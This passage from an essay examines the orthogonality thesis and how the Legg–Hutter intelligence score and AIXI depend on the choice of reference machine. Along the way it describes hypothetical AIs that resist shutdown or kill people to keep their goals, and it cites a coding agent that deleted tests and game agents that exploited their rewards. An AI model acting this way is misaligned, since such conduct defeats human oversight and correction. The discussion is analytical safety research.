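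If each plan has twenty steps with ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and the human-level AI would need about 3,000 years to ask the Oracle about them all at a billion questions a second. It would be much quicker to ask which plan is best for G. But then the Oracle has to be able to plan for any goal, and the critic denies that it can. The critic would still have to explain why an Oracle could find the best plan for curing a disease but not for making paperclips.

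Some people reject the thesis without misusing any words. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent being would realise that some things are worth pursuing, and if it were really rational it would pursue them. The essay puts the probability of the thesis at about 50 per cent. Bostrom would say that "really rational" brings in more than intelligence. That may be a good reply, but a critic could drop the phrase and claim that no mind can get extremely good at prediction without noticing these truths and caring about them. This would be a surprising fact about minds, and it is hard to see what evidence there is for it, but it does not contradict the meaning of "good at prediction".

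The strong form is easier to doubt. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that intelligence is "a neutral engine you can just bolt onto an arbitrary payload". As the agent's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, and the essay argues that in a competitive world it may therefore lose to agents that value intelligence and power for their own sake. Most of this argument concerns which agents are likely to win, which the thesis does not address. But if the extra work of reinterpreting the goal is significant, it would result from having that goal and would count against the strong form. The essay does not estimate how much extra work is involved. Agents that cared about human welfare would also have to do it, since human welfare is at least as hard to define in terms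 of physics as a paperclip.

Yudkowsky also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant chance that only some tractable goals can stay stable when a powerful but limited AI reflects on itself. The unstable goals might include ones that are friendly to humans, perhaps because an AI that retrains itself can supervise only goals about its own sense data. This is not Christiano's main hypothesis, but if true, it would make the strong form of the thesis false.

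Yudkowsky intends the strong form to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". He explicitly limits a goal's tractability to the difficulty of finding external actions that achieve it. It would count against the thesis if an agent found it especially hard to go on pursuing its goal, or to build successors that share it, whenever that goal was something other than being nice to all sapient life. Without this limit, a defender could make the strong form immune to all such doubts by counting every difficulty as part of the goal's own difficulty. If paperclip maximisers had trouble remaining paperclip maximisers, he could say that making paperclips is less tractable than we thought.

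### Exceptions

Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". One exception is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. If the agent became that more intelligent being, it could not prove the statement. Armstrong also mentions agents that want to be much less efficient, or want to impress people who would like them to be less efficient. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong adds the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible.

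Some goals are too complex for an intelligent agent to have. An agent could not act intelligently if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what the goal was.

An own-goal definition allows an even stranger exception, an agent whose only goal is to be bad at achieving its goal. If it succeeds, it is bad at achieving its goal and so has not succeeded, but if it fails, it has achieved its goal. On this definition, the agent can't have any level of intelligence. The paradox doesn't arise on a capacity definition, because the agent could be a superb planner, at least until it carried out a plan to make itself worse at planning.

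A sentence that is true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", has no exceptions. Bostrom's "more or less" allows exceptions, and we can't work out from any definition which goals they are or how many there are. To find out, we have to think about memory, computing time and how an agent's goals affect its own mind.

Armstrong responds to the exceptions by restricting the thesis. In his version, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are "of feasible complexity" and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. This allows impossible goals. He thinks an intelligent agent could want to disprove a basic rule of logic, and would quickly realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent. That is plausible if intelligence is a capacity, but it fits less well with his own test, which is whether the agent can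 effectively achieve its goals in general situations.

Restricting Armstrong's thesis to feasible goals risks making it true by definition and therefore useless. If a goal is "feasible" whenever an intelligent agent could have it, the thesis is only that intelligent agents can have any goal that intelligent agents can have. To avoid this, the definition of "feasible" must not mention which goals go with intelligence. It could, for example, limit how many bits it takes to state the goal. Then it is an open question whether every goal within the limit is compatible with high intelligence.

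Geraschenko (2016) suspects that defenders of the thesis do not always keep to this. In a comment on Yudkowsky's account, he complains that the thesis can be "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they rely on it. He asks whether an arbitrarily powerful agent could have circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Defenders have told him that it could not, because circular preferences do not count as goals. He thinks an agent that understood things like symmetry would very likely face further restrictions on its goals.

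A decent reason to exclude circular preferences is that an agent has to be able to do better or worse by its own standards, and someone who would always rather have a different drink cannot. We could give this reason before knowing whether such an agent could be intelligent. But if defenders excluded goals only after finding them incompatible with intelligence, no discovery could count against the thesis. The thesis would then be trivial in the same way as Parfit's Psychological Egoism, whose defenders can always say that anyone who knowingly sacrifices his own interests wasn't thinking clearly.

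## What a thesis true by definition can support

Geraschenko complained that people defend one thesis and rely on another. More recently, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2024) made the point more bluntly in *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*, calling the orthogonality thesis trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one reads it. Belrose then turns to Bostrom's wider case for fearing advanced AI.

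### Trivial, false or unintelligible

The thesis looks trivial if it means only that a superintelligent machine with bad goals is logically possible, since many possible things never happen. Belrose also thinks the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that make the thesis so easy to accept are bad.

The thesis is false if it means that a machine's intelligence is no evidence of its likely goals. People build machines for particular purposes and train them on particular data, so some combinations of intelligence and goals will be far more common than others. Defenders of the thesis on the forum LessWrong agree, and say no one should read it that way.

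The unintelligible reading is harder to identify, but Bostrom's graph suggests one. If its two axes, intelligence and goals, are statistically independent, they should be uncorrelated. Measuring a correlation requires numbers on both axes and a population of minds to sample, and goals have no natural order. If we ranked goals by how well they suit human beings and sampled only the machines that companies actually build, the question would make sense, but it would be about likelihood again.

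Belrose accuses Bostrom of treating something possible as probable in *Superintelligence* (2014). Defenders point to a passage where Bostrom makes two separate claims. He says that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence and humility. That follows from the mere possibility of a superintelligence without them. He also says that the first superintelligence may well have a goal like calculating the digits of pi unless its makers take special care, because a machine that cares only about such a goal is technically much easier to build than one that values human welfare.

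This is a claim about likelihood, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it. It was more plausible when people expected programmers to write a machine's goal by hand. Language models pick up human concerns from their training text, so it is not obvious that one would end up with the goal of calculating pi forever.

### What an obvious truth is good for

Suppose somebody proposes leaving the office keys with a locksmith because he is good with locks. A colleague answers that being good with locks is not the same as being honest. This is true by the meaning of the words, and it fully answers the proposal. But it is not evidence about how many locksmiths steal, so it gives no reason to change the locks.

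Defenders say much the same about orthogonality. One replied to Belrose that the thesis was always *meant* to be obvious, and is worth stating because some people seem to disagree with it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, likewise see an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become more moral as they perform better.

Another reply on LessWrong offers the young Yudkowsky as an example. He argued that whatever the ultimate goal turns out to be, whether joy, truth or freedom, a superintelligence could achieve it better than we can, so people should hurry to build one. The argument works only if the machine would pursue that goal. With "paperclips" in place of "joy", it would equally support building a machine that turns the world into paperclips.

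Other readers were not convinced that this makes the thesis important. They pointed out that one can reject the young Yudkowsky's argument for other reasons, and that the thesis could even encourage haste, because someone might conclude that if an AI can have any goal, we only need to give it a good one. Yudkowsky now concludes from the thesis that it is possible to build a nice AI and also possible to fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. Neither conclusion establishes how hard it is to succeed.

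An obvious truth is also no answer to a theory of why intelligent machines would become good, such as the idea that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence for this idea. He may be wrong, but he is not confusing skill with virtue, so pointing out the difference would not refute him.

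### One word with two meanings

An argument with true premises can still fail if a word changes meaning between them. Müller and Cannon believe this happens in the standard argument for existential risk from AI, which combines the orthogonality thesis with what they call the *singularity claim*, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.

They find the singularity claim plausible for *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. Bostrom himself defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every domain of interest. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the two premises use these different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the machine that escapes our control need not be one that could have any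 goal. General intelligence plausibly includes instrumental intelligence, but the thesis would then hold for only that part of the escaping machine's intelligence.

The argument would be valid if both premises used the same sense, but Müller and Cannon think that either choice makes one premise doubtful:

| Sense of "intelligence" | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| General | plausible | doubtful |
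| Instrumental | doubtful | plausible |

If we use the general sense of intelligence throughout, they think it would take substantial new arguments to make orthogonality credible. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see that there are better things to do. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do this too.

Now suppose we use the instrumental sense. AlphaGo already plays the board game Go better than any human, and it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything outside the game. In the usual stories, a chess computer becomes dangerous when it realises that it needs electricity and that people might cut off the supply. To realise this, it has to consider things outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out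 what the problem is.

They ask why a machine that can take this wider view would stop short of examining its own goal. Their example is "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go player. On the view they criticize, it could think "I cannot win if someone turns me off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances", but never "Keeping a promise is better than breaking it" or "Some things are more important than winning at Go". They find the line between the two groups of thoughts arbitrary.

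If we make the orthogonality thesis true by definition, by stipulating that "intelligence" means skill at reaching given goals, it becomes easy to accept, but we then have to show that machines with only that skill could escape our control. The choice of definition also matters more than the table suggests. Müller and Cannon cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an instrumental one, but if we measure intelligence by Υ, most agents that ignore reward cannot be highly intelligent, and the thesis fails in the instrumental row too.

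### Having a thought and acting on it

Müller and Cannon's own example suggests a reply. The general may give up a battle to win the war, revising her idea of the problem while keeping the same aim. Similarly, the chess computer considers the electricity supply because losing power would stop it from winning. Taking a wider view to find means is different from judging ends, and a machine could be extremely good at the first without changing its final goal.

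Such an agent could presumably think about its final goal too. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one of the two wrote that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis rules out even considering whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. A commenter replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Dung also distinguishes considering a proposition from being moved by it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care what it ought to do. Bostrom claims only that high intelligence can be combined with a strange goal, so Müller and Cannon are attacking a stronger claim.

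Another commenter tried to show what this is like from the inside with a thought experiment. Someone has locked up all of humanity in secret prisons and put you in a lifelike simulation, where the other "people" are not conscious. If White wins a certain game of Go, everybody goes free, and if Black wins, everybody is tortured forever. You would bribe Black's player without hesitation. You would fully understand the suggestion that it is more honourable to win by superior play, and you would ignore it. A machine that cared only about Go would act the same way even if no one were in prison.

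The discussion also produced a supposed counterexample, AIXI-tl, the computable relative of AIXI, which would be enormously capable and would never change its goal. The answer was that AIXI cannot reason about its goals in the first place. That is a good answer if "general intelligence" includes reasoning about one's goals. But it doesn't show that AIXI-tl would be easy to control, and the singularity claim is about control. (AIXI-tl would need far too much computing power to be a practical worry.)

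The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He asks what would happen if a paperclip maximiser wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead:

1. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for which is better.
2. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
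3. It therefore asks which choice will lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always to keep the goal it has.

The exceptions involve threats and bargains. In his example, a more powerful AI offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximiser changes its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

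Häggström also explains why AlphaGo+++ might never come to believe some claims, even if it can ask whether they are true. The more intelligent a machine is, the less likely it is to believe a falsehood, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means "fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and a superintelligent Go player would see that.

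This works only if value words get their meaning from the machine's own goal, which many philosophers deny. Häggström accepts that his defence would fail if three things were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, roughly the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. So at most about 41 per cent can hold both views, and Dung thinks that people who believe in moral truths are less likely than others to be internalists.

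People who reflect carefully can still reach different conclusions. Müller and Cannon imagine an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point is to have a good time. A commenter replied that another parent might reflect just as carefully and play to win, to teach the child that the world is hard. Moral insight also might not benefit humans, since Müller and Cannon think there is something to be said for the view that human extinction would be ethically best.

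I think Müller and Cannon are right that the argument often changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. We can avoid this by defining it as "skill at prediction and planning across all domains" in both premises. The orthogonality thesis is then a substantive claim, as it is under Bostrom's own capacity definition.

### Building good ends into the word

Some definitions of intelligence instead require good ends. Stoddard's does this by including "social value", and Yudkowsky mentions philosophers who favour "thick" definitions, on which an agent's ends must be reasonable. On such a definition, a paperclip maximiser is not intelligent, however good it is at making paperclips, and the orthogonality thesis is false by definition.

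Yudkowsky answers on Arbital, the website where his account of the thesis first appeared, that changing the definition does not change what the machine can do. If it can build Dyson spheres (structures that capture the energy of a star), it doesn't matter for safety whether we call it intelligent. Similarly, if a town defined "driver" to include only careful people, it would have no dangerous drivers by definition, but the number of crashes would stay the same.

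A thin definition of intelligence cannot make a machine dangerous or show that anyone could build it, just as a thick definition cannot make a machine harmless.

Dung finds a similar problem with an argument from internalism. The strongest version of internalism holds that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being motivated to avoid it. This seems to imply that a superintelligence that knew the moral truths would act on them. But suppose that a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement. As Dung remarks, "This is not comforting", since strong internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

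### Evolved values and installed wisdom

Several papers from 2026 connect or separate intelligence and values, and it is not always clear whether their claims are about machines or about the meaning of the word "intelligence".

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* extends its argument from organisms to language models. These models learn human values along with human knowledge, and they choose answers that are likely to satisfy their users, which are usually both correct and decent. If asked to design a system to maximise paperclip production, a model might propose new molecular techniques but would never propose using human flesh as raw material. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

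That is a factual claim, but it concerns what one kind of machine does by default, and the thesis requires only that some other machine be possible. The paper also claims that language models get their goals from their users' prompts. If so, the same skills already serve many different goals, within the limits set by training.

A more ambitious argument in the paper would, if it worked, count against the thesis itself. It relies on the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without first considering everything. People's many competing values direct their attention. A machine that judged every step only by its effect on paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and much else, and how its countermeasures might interfere with each other. No physically possible computer could consider all of this, so an agent with one overriding goal would be bad at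 achieving even that goal.

This is a claim about the world, but the argument shows only that no machine could find the *best* plan. Chess programs can't examine every possible game either, yet they beat all human players by concentrating on promising moves, and they have no aim besides winning. The paper is right that the real world is much messier than a board game, so a paperclip maker would need far better rules about what to ignore. It doesn't follow that those rules would have to include concern for people.

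In *Architectural Wisdom*, the computer scientist Edward Chang (2026) separates two abilities that the evolutionary account joins. He defines intelligence as accepting a goal and pursuing it, and wisdom as asking whether anyone should pursue it. He describes a coding agent that is told to clean up a software repository and deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code. Chang calls the agent intelligent but not wise, and he proposes a separate layer in AI systems to supply the wisdom.

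He considers the objection that wisdom is just what a sufficiently intelligent system does anyway. He answers in part that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and it isn't. But he has already defined intelligence as accepting goals, so a critic who defines it more broadly has no reason to agree, and this part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means.

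Chang also has evidence that doesn't depend on the definition. He says that language models have become dramatically more capable in three years but still flatter their users and make things up. That is some reason to doubt that greater capability will fix these faults by itself, although he concedes that smarter systems on average take better account of distant consequences and of the people affected. The coding agent is a weaker example. If the owner wanted reliable software, deleting the tests was a bad way to get it, and even under the most minimal definition of intelligence, that would be a lack of skill.

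People may also disagree about definitions because they want different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence into families. It describes the view that intelligence is inherently value-laden, and that disputes over the term reflect real conflicts over which abilities and futures are worth building towards. A company that counted good judgement as part of intelligence might test for it and end up with better machines. The definition would then make a practical difference, but only through what people did with it.

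### Leaving the word out

We can tell a verbal dispute from a real one by restating it without the word "intelligence" and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. If someone with a thick definition and someone with a thin one expect a machine to build the same factories and make the same number of paperclips, they disagree only about whether to call it intelligent. But if one of them thinks that caring only about paperclips would make the machine worse at engineering, they have a real disagreement that evidence could help settle.

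Belrose and the defenders on LessWrong largely agree that a machine could plan better than any person and still want something awful, but they disagree about how likely people are to build one. Müller and Cannon's dispute with Häggström also passes the test, since it can be stated as whether a machine that planned well enough to escape human control would drop a goal that people find pointless or cruel. Häggström thinks it would rarely or never drop the goal unless his Tall Order is true, while Müller and Cannon see no good reason to rule out that it would.

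Sometimes we also have to avoid the word "goal". The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He admits "a bit of circularity" in this answer. If we always answer this way, no behaviour could show that a machine had revised its final goal. If we avoid both "intelligence" and "goal", the question is how a machine that has been making paperclips with great skill would behave after learning everything we could teach it about ethics.

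Dung takes some evidence from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Programs trained on video games often find ways to collect points without playing as intended, such as going round in circles indefinitely. Getting better at collecting points does not make them stop. But these programs have no knowledge of ethics, and Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

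## How the reference machine decides the score

The Legg–Hutter score Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the environment's shortest program. The reference machine sets the language for these programs, and a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Legg and Hutter do not specify a machine because they expected the choice to matter little. But changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, and for any agent that a computer could run, some machine puts it close to the top.

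### Why equal weights measure nothing

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. One could instead choose a finite collection and weight each environment equally, but the *No Free Lunch* theorems show that equal weighting can give every agent the same average score.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of these theorems in 1997. Imagine someone searching a row of boxes for the largest sum of money, opening one at a time and never the same one twice. If every way of filling the boxes is equally likely, all search methods need to open the same number of boxes on average. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that a searcher who always moves towards larger sums then does no better than one who always moves towards smaller ones.

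This is because the open boxes provide no information about the closed ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the example of the colour of the sky in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies are no evidence that the sky will be blue tomorrow.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves a similar result for agents. Hibbard's environments have a finite number of states, and each action leads to a new state, an observation and a reward. He assumes that no state ever repeats and that environments with the same number of states have the same weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the possible rewards are 0 and 1.

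His proof pairs environments that differ only in whether a certain action in a certain state gives a reward of 0 or 1. The two have the same number of states and therefore the same weight. An agent cannot tell them apart until it takes that action in that state, which it can do only once. So it is as likely to get 1 there as 0, however clever it is.

The ban on repeated states is essential. Suppose an environment has a single state and two buttons. Each button either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, and all four combinations are equally likely. An agent can press A, then press it again if it gave 1 and switch to B if it gave 0. This agent averages 0.5 on the first press and 0.75 on the second. If the second press happened in a new state, the first result would give the agent no information about the second, and it would average 0.5 on both presses.

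Hibbard thinks the physical universe meets his condition. One estimate limits it to 10⁹⁰ bits, which gives it a finite number of states, and the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from ever returning to exactly the same state. But if we averaged over all such universes with equal weight, a reward seeker, a random agent and a reward minimiser would all score 0.5. The orthogonality thesis would be trivially true on this measure, because all agents would be equally intelligent whatever their goals.

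Legg and Hutter reply that their weights are unequal, but unequal weights are not always enough to prevent a tie. In the search for money, all methods still tie if every arrangement of the same contents is equally likely, even when some sets of contents are more likely than others.

Simplicity weights break the tie between search methods. Suppose one of a million boxes contains a prize. "The first box" takes only a few bits to describe, but most positions take about 20, so a searcher who starts with the first box has an advantage. Everitt and colleagues prove that simplicity weights always favour some methods over others once there are enough boxes. The number needed depends only on the reference machine.

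Simplicity weights help less than one might expect. If the prize is equally likely to be anywhere, any method opens about 500,000 boxes on average to find it. With simplicity weights, the average still grows in proportion to the number of boxes, even for an ideal searcher with unlimited computing power, because a single hidden prize is simple to describe but hard to find. But the constant of proportionality may be tiny, so the theorem does not rule out large differences between methods in practice.

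### The invariance theorem

Legg and Hutter's main reason for not worrying about the reference machine is the *invariance theorem*. Suppose an object's shortest program on one machine is 500 bits long. A second universal machine can imitate the first if we give it a suitable program, which might take 200 bits. The imitation program followed by the original 500 bits will then produce the object on the second machine, so its complexity there is at most 700 bits. The same argument works in the other direction. So for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that

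|K(x) on one machine − K(x) on the other| ≤ c for every object x

The constant depends on the two machines but not on x. This makes Kolmogorov complexity a good measure for large objects. If a file has a complexity of a million bits, a difference of 200 bits hardly matters.

However, Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), so a difference of c bits in K can multiply or divide a weight by as much as 2^c, which is about 1,000 for 10 bits and about 10⁶⁰ for 200 bits. The measure also gives the most weight to the environments with the shortest programs, where a few extra bits make the largest relative difference to K. The theorem limits the relative change in K most tightly for complex environments, which barely affect the score.

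A small machine shows how such differences arise. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) wanted a standard for how well language models infer rules from examples. They used a machine with only five kinds of instruction and ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. The machine's memory starts full of zeros, so short programs print zeros more easily than ones. Weighting the programs by simplicity gave only a 28 per cent probability that an output would begin with a 1.

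Ozelim and Zenil removed the machine's bias between 0 and 1, which simplicity does not justify, by combining the machine with a mirror image that swaps the two digits. They still warn that the models' scores and rankings may change on another machine.

Legg and Hutter made a similar admission in 2007, writing that "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine". They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that both machines were simple. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that are part of the world they predict, uses the universal prior to avoid an arbitrary choice of beliefs. It concedes more bluntly that this introduces an arbitrary choice of machine.

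### Reversing a ranking

The earlier example with three environments shows how easily this can happen. The generalist earned 0.6 in each environment, while the specialist earned 0.1 in two of them and 1.0 in the third. When the environments had complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, the generalist scored much higher overall.

Now suppose another reference machine assigns the same three environments complexities of 4, 5 and 1 bits. Their weights become 1/16, 1/32 and 1/2. The agents behave as before and earn the same rewards, but the specialist's best environment is now the simplest.

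| Agent | Υ with complexities 2, 3 and 5 | Υ with complexities 4, 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.244 | 0.356 |
| Specialist | 0.069 | 0.509 |

No complexity has changed by more than 4 bits, so the example is consistent with an invariance theorem whose constant is only 4.

The theorem does guarantee that very large leads survive. If no complexity changes by more than c bits, no agent's score can rise or fall by more than a factor of 2^c. In the worst case, the leader's score falls by that factor while its rival's rises by it, so a lead is safe only if it is larger than 2^c × 2^c, or 4^c. If c is 4, the leader must score more than 256 times as much as its rival. The generalist's original score was only about 3.5 times the specialist's.

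Leads of that size may be impossible. The class of environments includes one that always gives full reward, whatever the agent does. If its complexity is 10 bits, every agent scores at least 1/1,024. No agent can score more than 1, so none can score more than 1,024 times as much as another. The guarantee then covers no pair of agents when the constant for the two machines is 5 bits or more, because 4⁵ is 1,024.

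### A machine for any environment

Hibbard proved that a reference machine can make almost the whole score depend on a single environment. Choose any environment μ and any small number ε. There is then a universal machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(μ, π)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(μ, π)/2 + ε

In other words, every agent's score is half its expected reward in μ, give or take less than ε.

To construct the machine for ε = 0.01, start with any ordinary universal machine and change what its programs do:

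- The one-bit program "1" runs μ.
- A program that begins with between one and seven zeros, followed by a 1, never finishes.
- A program that begins with eight zeros runs whatever follows them on the ordinary machine.

The new machine is still universal, because any ordinary program works on it once we put eight zeros in front. But μ now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of 1/2. The eight zeros divide every other environment's weight by 256, so all the others together can add at most 1/256, or about 0.004, to any agent's score.

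If μ is a game of chess against an opponent that Deep Blue always beats, Deep Blue scores at least 0.5. Legg and Hutter's basic learner, which they ranked above Deep Blue, scores less than 0.01 if it always loses to that opponent.

We could instead choose the version of the button game in which B pays. The symbol seeker presses B every time because it wants to see the symbol, so it scores about 0.5. The reward seeker presses A first and scores about 0.25, the same as an agent that presses at random. It is still as good as before at learning which button pays, but the new machine gives higher scores to agents that start with B.

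Hibbard thought it would be interesting to construct a machine on which all agents have the same score to within ε. We can get one from his own result by taking μ to be the environment that always gives full reward. Every agent has value 1 in that environment, so every agent scores between 0.5 and 0.51.

Milder versions of the problem affect every reference machine. Hibbard argued that longer programs produce harder tests and arguably deserve more weight, but he recognised that the weights of infinitely many environments must shrink towards zero if their total is finite. So for any ε > 0, a finite number of environments determines all but ε of the score. An agent that makes a few lucky early moves in these environments may outscore a more intelligent one, even if the other does better in all the remaining environments.

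### Making AIXI stupid

Genewein and colleagues call AIXI the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter measure, which is true only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. Hibbard noticed that an environment could contain a table of AIXI's possible moves in the first n cycles and reward only agents that move differently. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, another agent could outscore AIXI.

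Leike and Hutter took this much further. Their main tool is the fact that a universal prior only has to give every environment some positive weight. We can therefore take any universal prior, shrink all its weights to 1 per cent of their former size, give the remaining 99 per cent to one computable environment of our choice, and still have a universal prior.

Suppose that AIXI's first action on its own machine is "left". Now suppose that an environment gives zero reward forever to any agent that starts with "left", and full reward forever to any other agent. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with "right" scores at least 0.99, even if it does nothing sensible afterwards. No agent can score between 0.01 and 0.99, and the first action alone decides which side of this gap an agent is on.

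Leike and Hutter also show a problem that doesn't come from an unfair test. They leave the test alone and change the machine that AIXI uses for its own beliefs. They call the resulting prior the *dogmatic prior*.

Let π be any computable policy, however foolish, and let ξ be the weighted mixture of environments from an ordinary universal prior. Leike and Hutter define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it zero reward forever, which they call hell. The new mixture of environments is

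½ν + (ε/2)ξ

With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.005 for ξ. (They need not add up to 1.) An agent with these beliefs reasons as follows:

1. As long as it follows π, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations and rewards. Nothing it sees can favour one over the other, so ν remains 100 times as likely as ξ. The probabilities are about 0.9901 for ν and 0.0099 for ξ.
2. If it departs from π, it gets nothing in ν. In ξ it might do very well, but the most it could get is 1. Departing is therefore worth at most 0.0099.
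3. If it follows π, it expects the same reward in ν as in ξ. Whenever that is more than 0.01, it should follow π.

Suppose that under the ordinary mixture, π can expect a reward of 0.05 and the best alternative 0.9. An AIXI with ordinary beliefs would switch at once. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior values the alternative at 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009, and sticks with π. It reasons correctly and maximises expected reward given its beliefs. It never discovers that there is no hell, because it would have to depart from π to find out.

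These failures can occur in ordinary tasks. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third right, which is worse than guessing at random. If the task is to choose between slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something, however little.

A dogmatic prior can also spread its weight over many environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) pairs every environment with a partner that behaves identically while the agent follows π and sends the agent to hell if it deviates. If each partner has far more weight than the original, the effect is the same as with one overwhelmingly likely environment.

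With discounting, rewards in the distant future hardly count, so AIXI only has to follow π for a limited time to get almost the same score. Only finitely many histories are possible in that time, and π's expected future reward is above zero after each of them. Leike and Hutter choose an ε smaller than all of these values, and AIXI then copies π for that whole time.

The choice of reference machine can make AIXI score almost as low as any agent can. A finite look-up table can score as close as we like to the agent that minimises reward. If we choose a reference machine that makes AIXI copy such a table, AIXI scores almost as badly when measured with the ordinary reference machine, even though it still maximises reward perfectly on its own machine.

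### Making anything clever

The dogmatic prior can also be used to score agents, rather than to represent an agent's beliefs. The agent with the highest score then copies π almost exactly, so π must score very close to the maximum. Since π can be any computable policy, Leike and Hutter conclude that for some reference machine, even a policy of doing nothing has an intelligence score within ε of the maximum.

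An agent can be near the top of such a scale and still have a low score. If doing nothing scores 0.2 in the ordinary mixture, the best score under the dogmatic prior will be only about 0.1. But we can raise the best score by giving 99 per cent of the weight to an environment that gives full reward until the agent acts and no reward from then on. An agent that always does nothing then scores at least 0.99, and an agent that acts in the first cycle scores at most 0.01.

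The orthogonality thesis says that agents with very different goals can all reach the *same* high level of intelligence, which requires one scale for all of them. A computable agent that cares only about paperclips has a policy like any other, so some reference machine gives it a Υ score near the top. This doesn't establish the thesis for Υ, because the machine can be different for each agent. Similarly, every pupil in a school could come top of an exam written for them, but this would not show that they could all do well in the same exam.

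On any fixed machine, a paperclip maker can still score highly only by earning a lot of reward under that machine's weights.

Requiring each environment to have the same weight as its dual, as Alexander and Hutter do, doesn't help either. We could still put nearly half the weight on an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and nearly half on its dual, which always gives −1. The two would cancel out for every agent, so every score, including AIXI's, would be close to 0.

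Leike and Hutter also constructed a reference machine that gives every agent exactly the same score, as long as the agents care only about their first m cycles. Suppose there are two possible actions and m is 10. The machine reads ten extra bits at the start of every program and uses one in each cycle. If the bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it.

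All 1,024 settings of the ten bits are equally likely. Whatever the agent does, its action has an even chance of being swapped, so every policy has the same expected reward. This brings back the No Free Lunch result under a universal prior, even though the environments have unequal weights. The result depends on the lifetime, since an agent that cared about an eleventh cycle could still do better or worse than others on the same machine.

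### Optimality without weights

One response is to compare agents without weighting the environments. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not depend on complexity, so the choice of machine cannot affect which agents satisfy it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

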